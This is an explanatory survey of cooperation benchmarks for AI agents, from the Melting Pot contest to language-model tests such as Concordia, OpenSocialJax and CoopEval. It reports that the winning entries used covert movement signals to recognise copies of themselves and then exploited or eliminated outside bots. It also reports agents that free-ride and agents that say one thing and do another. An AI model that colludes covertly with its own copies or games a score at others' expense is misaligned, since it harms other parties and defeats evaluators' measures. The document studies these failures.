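Allelopathic Harvest has sixteen players and 348 berry plants, initially one third red, one third green and one third blue. At each step an unripe berry ripens with probability $5 \times 10^{-6}\,b$, where $b$ is the number of plants of its colour. With the colours evenly mixed and all berries unripe, about 0.2 berries ripen per step across the map. If every plant had the same colour, about 0.6 would. Players can replant unripe berries in another colour, but they earn nothing for it. Half the players get 2 points for each red berry and 1 for any other, and half get 2 for green. Everyone gains from settling on one colour, even players who prefer a different one, because berries then ripen three times as fast, which outweighs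 the drop in their average reward from 4/3 points per berry to 1. The players' interests conflict over which colour to choose and who does the planting.

In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn rewards by claiming walls with a beam. They can also break through walls and attack their neighbours, and eliminated players do not return.

The contest had three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | What teams could see | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
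| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development | 22 public | Code, bots and scores | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 held-out | Scores only | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | 51 held-out | Nothing until the end | 80 | 23 | 8 |

For the final, each team chose up to three of its earlier submissions, and the best one counted. The test was less strict than the original protocol in two ways. Teams could use the public scenarios as they liked, and one team trained against the bots in them, though it found little benefit. The 12 practice scenarios were also among the 51 in the final, so teams could adjust their agents using scores from nearly a quarter of the test.

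AIcrowd (2023), the platform that hosted the contest, published the scoring rule in advance. In each scenario, the worst baseline scored 0 and the best scored 1. The rule averaged a team's scores within each game and then across the four games. Scores could go above 1, so a very high score in one game could make up for failure in another. For example, a team with hypothetical scores of 3.0, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.1 would average 1.3 and beat a team that scored 1.2 in every game. The eight teams that finished above 1 beat the best baseline on average, but not necessarily in each game.

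### How the winning entry recognised its own side

The winners, Team Marlshmallows, wrote a set of rules for playing each game instead of training agents, and refined the rules after watching how they performed. This worked partly because the games are easy for a person to understand.

Agents could not send each other messages, but they could watch each other move. In Territory, the team's players opened the game by turning and firing the claiming beam in a fixed sequence. A neighbour that didn't do the same had to be a bot. Players who met later fired the claiming beam once to identify themselves. Since there were only eight other players to greet, anyone seen firing it more than eight times also had to be a bot. From step 70, the team's players broke through walls to take areas that were unclaimed or held by bots. They attacked bots within reach and kept out of the bots' line of fire.

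In Clean Up, the team's players walked to the west wall and lined up. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest of the line became harvesters. A cleaner left for the orchard if it had seen no dirt for 20 steps or if enough other players were already in the water, and it returned to the water when the apples ran out. Any teammate that had not reached the wall in time became an extra cleaner. This method addresses the problem that independent drawing creates, because identical agents can still divide the work by where they stand.

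The rules for the other two games were simpler. In Allelopathic Harvest, the players ate ripe berries, turned other berries red and fired at green players who came within range. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they preferred red tokens, which stand for defection, and took green ones only when they saw no red.

Several other teams also looked for ways to tell their own agents from the bots, which was useful because the bots' rewards did not count. Team monkey_king lined its agents up in Clean Up and assigned jobs according to how many teammates had arrived. Team rookie, which trained neural networks but added scripted behaviour, wanted its agents in Allelopathic Harvest to turn blue, an unpopular colour that would mark them as friends. It had mixed up the codes for red and blue, however, and noticed only on the last day. MeltingTeam wrote that the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to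 cooperate with its own agents and defect against everyone else. But it could not see how to use images to tell the two groups apart, so it trained its agents simply to cooperate.

### The score against the definition

The contest's score measures the first part of the definition, reaching one's own goals, directly. The results are much less reassuring about the rest.

Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, and Trivedi and colleagues found that this was especially severe with hand-coded entries. In one recorded episode of Territory, two focal players work together to eliminate the only outsider, then share the territory. They call this behavior antisocial. Some attacks on strangers might be defensible, since the lone visitor in one public Territory scenario is an aggressor. In another, the visitor's walls are just as valuable, but it is a bot that does nothing.

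Low background returns do not prove that the total fell. When focal players take over a bot's walls, they may gain about as much as the bot loses, and the organisers define welfare by the sum alone. In Clean Up, taking advantage of the bots can even be efficient. Trivedi and colleagues describe focal players who line up to recognise each other, start cleaning so that the bots join in, and then leave to eat apples while the bots keep cleaning. The river stays clean, so the apples keep growing. As in the first release, the score does not distinguish between raising everyone's rewards and moving rewards to one's own side, so it cannot measure whether agents promote welfare.

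The definition also requires success across a wide range of environments and partners. The top two teams did very well in some games and very badly in others, which the averaging rule allowed. The winning agents could identify and outplay bots they had never met, which is a real skill at dealing with strangers, but hardly the one the organisers meant to encourage.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, later tried to separate cooperative ability from general competence. They started from labels that the organisers had given each scenario, such as whether it calls for reciprocity or for following a convention, and kept seven that went with lower scores. For each entry they fitted a model that predicts the score in scenario $i$ as

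$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\big[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\big].$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if label $j$ applies to the scenario and 0 if not, $\theta_j$ is the entry's estimated ability to meet that demand, and $\rho$ is a base rate for demands that are absent. The winning team's three entries scored about 0.98 for visiting a group of bots but about 0.41 for reciprocity. Two entries from a lower-ranked team scored above 0.8 for reciprocity.

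Higher-ranked entries also had higher base rates. Tešić and colleagues take this to mean that the leaders gained much of their advantage where cooperation was not needed, but the base rates are weak evidence for that. Many of the labels apply to only a few scenarios, so the base rate $\rho$ enters almost every prediction several times, and an entry with high scores will tend to get a high base rate whatever the reason for those scores. The low reciprocity estimates are more informative, but the model ignores which game a scenario belongs to, so they may partly reflect the winner's poor results in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

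### What the organisers concluded

Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons. First, they had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal players and bots, and had not anticipated that people would write rules to do so. Second, ranking teams by their results in each game would have kept them from winning by doing well in only a few, and the final scenarios should have differed more from the public ones. Third, judging entries by several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour. One obvious measure is the reward the bots earn, which DeepMind had proposed as a secondary measure from the start.

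The contest met one of its aims, which Trivedi and colleagues had described in the conference programme as finding out what kinds of solution current definitions of cooperative intelligence lead to. Many of the same people later organised a 2024 contest for language-model agents, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025).

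The organisers nevertheless defended the ranking as robust. To check whether a few unusual episodes had decided it, they dropped the top and bottom quarters of the episodes and averaged the rest. The teams stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them became much smaller. This check addresses outliers but not the doubts about what the score measures, because a team whose agents excluded strangers in every episode would do well on either average.

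## From trained bots to language-model agents, 2024–2026

Melting Pot combined a set of games with a method for testing agents on partners they had never encountered. Most later projects either reuse the games, usually without the unfamiliar partners, or apply the method to new games. Many of the players are now language models, the programs behind chatbots, which are given a description of the situation and respond with their next move. They do not need to be trained on the game first, but their training text may have included a great deal about social dilemmas, so it is harder to say what counts as unfamiliar to them.

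### Commons Harvest in words

Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues made an early attempt to put language models into Melting Pot in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024). They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models now several generations old, in Commons Harvest, where apples grow back only near other apples.

The team first considered showing the models the map as a grid of symbols, but the models had trouble reasoning about positions in it, so the team wrote a program that describes each object in a sentence with coordinates, such as an apple at [9, 20] on tree 6. An agent receives the ten nearest observations, stores them in a memory, makes a plan and picks a command, such as going to a position, exploring or immobilising another player. Ordinary code then carries out the command. Leibo and colleagues had wanted agents to learn both what to do and how to do it, but in this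 version the models mainly choose what to do.

Three agents played ten simulations under each of several instructions. Those told to be cooperative earned the least, those told to be selfish earned more, and those with no assigned personality earned the most. Mosquera and colleagues attribute this mainly to attacks, which removed a player from the game for five steps. The "cooperative" agents rarely attacked, even when that was the only way to stop someone from stripping a tree. Agents moved towards the last apple on a tree about as often under every instruction, although eating it kills the tree. The models seem to have treated "cooperative" as meaning "peaceful", without applying it to how many apples they picked.

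In one test, two language-model agents shared the map with two of Melting Pot's own bots, which over-harvest and attack. The bots earned more on average, but at least one agent earned more than a bot in half of the simulations. Mosquera and colleagues conclude that the agents sometimes held back for later rewards, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the agents or the bots stripped more trees, so the conclusion has little support. In another test, the team told all three agents that one of them, Pedro, was entirely selfish, and the other two aimed 86% of their attacks at Pedro. The agents could use information they were given about a partner, but Melting Pot's scenarios often require agents to learn about their partners by watching them.

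### Concordia and the 2024 contest

Leibo's group kept the method but replaced the games. In Concordia, a text-based simulator the group introduced in 2023, players state their intended actions in ordinary sentences. A program called the game master, like the referee in a tabletop role-playing game, decides what happens and tells the players what they observe. Each character has its own memories, personality and social position. The agent's developer does not know these in advance.

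Concordia was the basis for a contest at NeurIPS 2024, whose results appear in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The organisers kept Melting Pot's substrates, background populations, and resident and visitor modes. The five substrates were text games:

| Substrate | Situation | Source of conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose pubs, some of which close unexpectedly | Everyone wants company, but favourite pubs differ |
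| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Both sides gain from a deal but want different prices |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide whether to strike or work | A big enough strike raises all wages, but strikers lose pay |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Both need the defence, and each has its own people to satisfy |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt | The same as in those matrix games |

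Twenty-five teams entered final agents, all running on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams supplied only the code around it, which could manage an agent's memory, do calculations or break a decision into several questions. Using one model kept wealthier teams from winning with a better one, but it also means the results are weak evidence of what stronger models could do. Participants said their hardest problem was the model's behaviour and reasoning, including agents that said one thing and did another.

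The organisers scaled each score between the lowest and highest results theoretically possible in that scenario. This avoids a fault in Melting Pot's scale, which used the best available agent's score as the maximum even if that agent played badly. The average entry scored 0.426, and only five entries clearly beat a baseline called the "rational agent".

The organisers had labelled each scenario in advance with the skills it seemed to need. Labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with an expected score 10 to 20 percentage points lower. The organisers took this as a sign that the contest was measuring cooperation. But there were only 14 held-out scenarios, built from five games, so the lower scores may partly reflect other things that made a particular game hard for a small model.

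As in 2023, each agent's cooperation score was its own reward, on the assumption that agents could do well only by finding mutual gains. Some teams again tried to have their agents recognise their own side, a technique that had helped win the 2023 contest. The entry Sherlock tried to identify copies of itself and changed strategy if it found any, and Secret AIgent also had a way to detect clones. They finished 23rd and 20th of 26, counting the baseline, so the technique brought no obvious advantage.

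The ranking of the top entries depended heavily on which opponents they faced. The organisers ranked entries by Elo, a chess rating system based on pairwise results. The leading entry, MegaMind, had 1,588 points, only 24 more than the fourth-placed entry, a gap that on the usual chess scale means winning about 53% of encounters. When the top five and the baseline then played one another, the fourth-placed entry won and MegaMind came last by Elo, behind the baseline. Three other ranking methods put MegaMind fourth of the six.

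Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the development scenarios than in the final. The organisers therefore caution that the low scores may reflect overfitting to those scenarios rather than a limit on how well language models can cooperate. Held-out scenarios are meant to expose such overfitting, so the contest worked as a test of the entries, but it is a poor guide to how well the underlying models can cooperate.

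### Faster games and other uses

Researchers still used Melting Pot's games for reinforcement learning, but training agents in them is slow. Guo and colleagues rebuilt nine of the games in *SocialJax*, which runs thousands of copies at once on a graphics processor. A billion training steps in the game Coins take under three hours, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours in the Melting Pot version, depending on the training software. Across the suite, training is at least 50 times faster.

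The main *SocialJax* experiments use Melting Pot's games but not its held-out partners. They measure how agents perform in the groups they trained in, and mix cooperating with defecting agents only to draw Schelling diagrams. The results do help explain the "lazy agent" problem, which the Melting Pot team had earlier suspected in prosocial agents. In Clean Up, selfish groups earned nothing, groups that shared all rewards equally earned 970, and groups in which each agent valued a partner's reward half as much as its own earned 1,780. Keeping some self-interest evidently made it easier for agents to learn which of their own actions led to rewards.

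*Bidirectional Distillation* (2025) keeps Melting Pot's games and method, and reports scaled focal per-capita returns on test scenarios from five games. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) also places its learners with pre-trained teammates, in six games. No scores for current language models on the official scenarios have turned up. The closest test was Mosquera and colleagues' match against two of the bots, which used a modified game and old models. How a 2026 model would do on the original test is therefore unknown, and can't be inferred from the low baseline scores of 2022.

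Other researchers use the games for purposes that have little to do with cooperation, so a result "on Melting Pot" may involve neither unfamiliar partners nor social dilemmas. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the players new goals. In its version of Commons Harvest, a player only has to collect one apple and avoid ever being hit by the beam, so over-harvesting hardly matters. Its version of Territory is a race between two players to claim a resource first, a game of pure conflict. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) trains agents to act out different personas in three of the games and checks whether their behaviour reveals which persona they have. It tests them on personas held out from training rather than with unfamiliar partners.

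### Games with hidden rules

*OpenSocialJax*, which Guo and colleagues released in October 2026 with Leibo as a co-author, also keeps two of the games and drops the bots. The unfamiliar part is the rules, so players must discover how the world works while dealing with one another.

In OpenCleanup, waste in the river comes in five colours and three shades. Players must turn dark waste into medium, medium into light, and light into clean water. They make a tool by picking up two items in order, and there are four kinds of item, which gives 16 possible pairs. Seven pairs work, each in a different way, so there are $16!/9! = 57{,}657{,}600$ possible rule sets. In OpenHarvest, apples come in five colours and go from unripe to ripe to overripe. For each colour, one hidden ordering ranks the three stages by reward, and another ranks them by how fast the apple grows back after being harvested at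 that stage. Each ordering has six possibilities, giving $6^{10} = 60{,}466{,}176$ rule sets.

The team tested eight models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, and five open models from other developers. Each model played in teams of five copies of itself. An episode consisted of five trials of up to 400 steps each, all with the same map and rules. Between trials, the agents kept a record of the rules they had discovered and a short list of lessons in their own words. They could not talk to each other or see each other's scores. Their instructions defined an agent's score as what that agent itself ate. Each model played only three episodes of each game, so small differences between models mean little.

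Most models did better in OpenCleanup after the first trial, once they knew some of the working tools. But in nearly every team, cleaning then fell to fewer agents. The team measured this by the effective number of cleaners,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the cleaning. Five equal shares give 5. If one agent does 60% and the other four do 10% each, the result is $1/(0.36 + 0.04) = 2.5$.

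The number could fall because agents are free-riding or because they have divided the work sensibly, so Guo and colleagues also looked at the total amount of cleaning. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, one of the open models, kept cleaning a lot and their returns held steady or rose, which looks like a division of labour. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which looks like free-riding. The agents' notes give an example from a GPT-6-Luna team. In one trial, an agent cleared 49 patches of waste and ate nothing, while another ate 39 apples without going near the river. The second agent noted that putting the orchard first had worked. Since agents see only their own apples, they can easily credit the harvest to their own harvesting.

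In OpenHarvest, every team exhausted the orchard in every trial. Judging the teams by that alone is harsh, because the agents knew when a trial would end and had nothing to lose by eating the last apples just before then. But the GPT-6 and open models stripped the orchard early and did not improve with experience.

Through the second trial, Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchards alive much longer than the other models did. From the third, nearly all of its agents concluded that holding back was pointless because the other agents, which were copies of the same model, would take the apples anyway. Claude's average return of 13.5 was still well above GPT-6-Sol's 10.2 and the 8.3 to 9.3 of the rest, but restraint explains only part of the lead. Claude took 72% of its apples at their most valuable stage, while no other model took more than 52% at that stage. Dividing returns by points per apple gives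 roughly 16 apples per agent for Claude and 14 for the other models. GPT-6-Sol identified slightly more of the hidden payoffs than Claude did but made less use of them.

### One cooperator among four other models

The team also put five different models in one game: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and three of the open models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. In OpenCleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. Claude wrote in its notes that one of the other models never cleaned, but Claude kept cleaning anyway. The mixed group collected more apples than any single-model group except the all-Claude one. Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

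Guo and colleagues describe this as a cooperator sacrificing its own reward for the public good, but Claude's cleaning may also have been in its own interest. Their Schelling diagram for OpenCleanup, made with GPT-6-Luna agents, shows that a lone cooperator earns more than a player in a group where everybody defects, because no apples grow unless someone cleans. Claude earned less than it did in a team of Claudes, but the experiment did not test whether it would have earned more if it had stopped cleaning.

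In OpenHarvest, Claude still picked apples at their best stage but stopped leaving any to regrow. One of its notes reads, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." The orchard died as quickly as it did with teams of the weaker models, and Claude's return fell to their level. In the river-cleaning game, one agent can clean the river for everybody, but in OpenHarvest the other four agents can take any apples it leaves on a tree. Punishment might have helped, as it did in 2018, when one envious agent that could impose a heavy fine was able to protect an orchard. In OpenHarvest, a player hit by the beam loses only 12 steps and the time it takes to walk back, and Claude noted that hitting the worst offender once or twice had not stopped it.

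These mixed games resemble Melting Pot's visitor mode, but all five players are under test and change their behaviour from trial to trial. Each model's result therefore depends on the other four, and the team tried only one combination of models. Melting Pot's designers, by contrast, built each bot to pose a particular problem, so if an agent fails, they know what it failed to respond to. The single-model teams are closer to Melting Pot's universalization test, which uses copies of one policy for every player.

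### Dilemmas with and without a way out

OpenSocialJax agents had few ways to make cooperation worthwhile. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such ways matter. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, four simple dilemmas, among them the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. In one-shot games without them, all of the recent models defected nearly every time. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, sometimes because it chose at random to stay unpredictable.

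The instructions told each model to maximise its own points, and in a single Prisoner's Dilemma defection does that. The result therefore shows that the models can identify the move that earns the most points, but it is weak evidence about what they would do with other instructions. The more informative part of the study adds four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. The scores below run from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates.

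| Mechanism | How it works | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Players choose once | 0.07 |
| Reputation | Partners change each round, and players see a partner's record | 0.23–0.32 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time | 0.59 |
| Mediation | Players may let a third party choose for them, by a rule they know in advance | 0.70 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 0.80 |

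In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose the players agree to a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays that player 2. Defecting against a cooperator then yields $3 - 2 = 1$, less than the 2 from cooperating, and cooperating with a defector yields $0 + 2 = 2$, more than the 1 from defecting. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

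Reputation did much worse than repetition, which matters for agents that deal with strangers. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. A fuller record that also covered the partner's earlier partners lowered the score from 0.32 to 0.23.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. The score fell to 0.02 with no mechanism, but rose to 0.99 or higher with repetition, mediation or contracts because models that defected lost users. Repetition works among rational players only if they don't know which round is the last. The OpenSocialJax agents met the same partners in all five trials, but each prompt told them the current trial and step and the total number of each.
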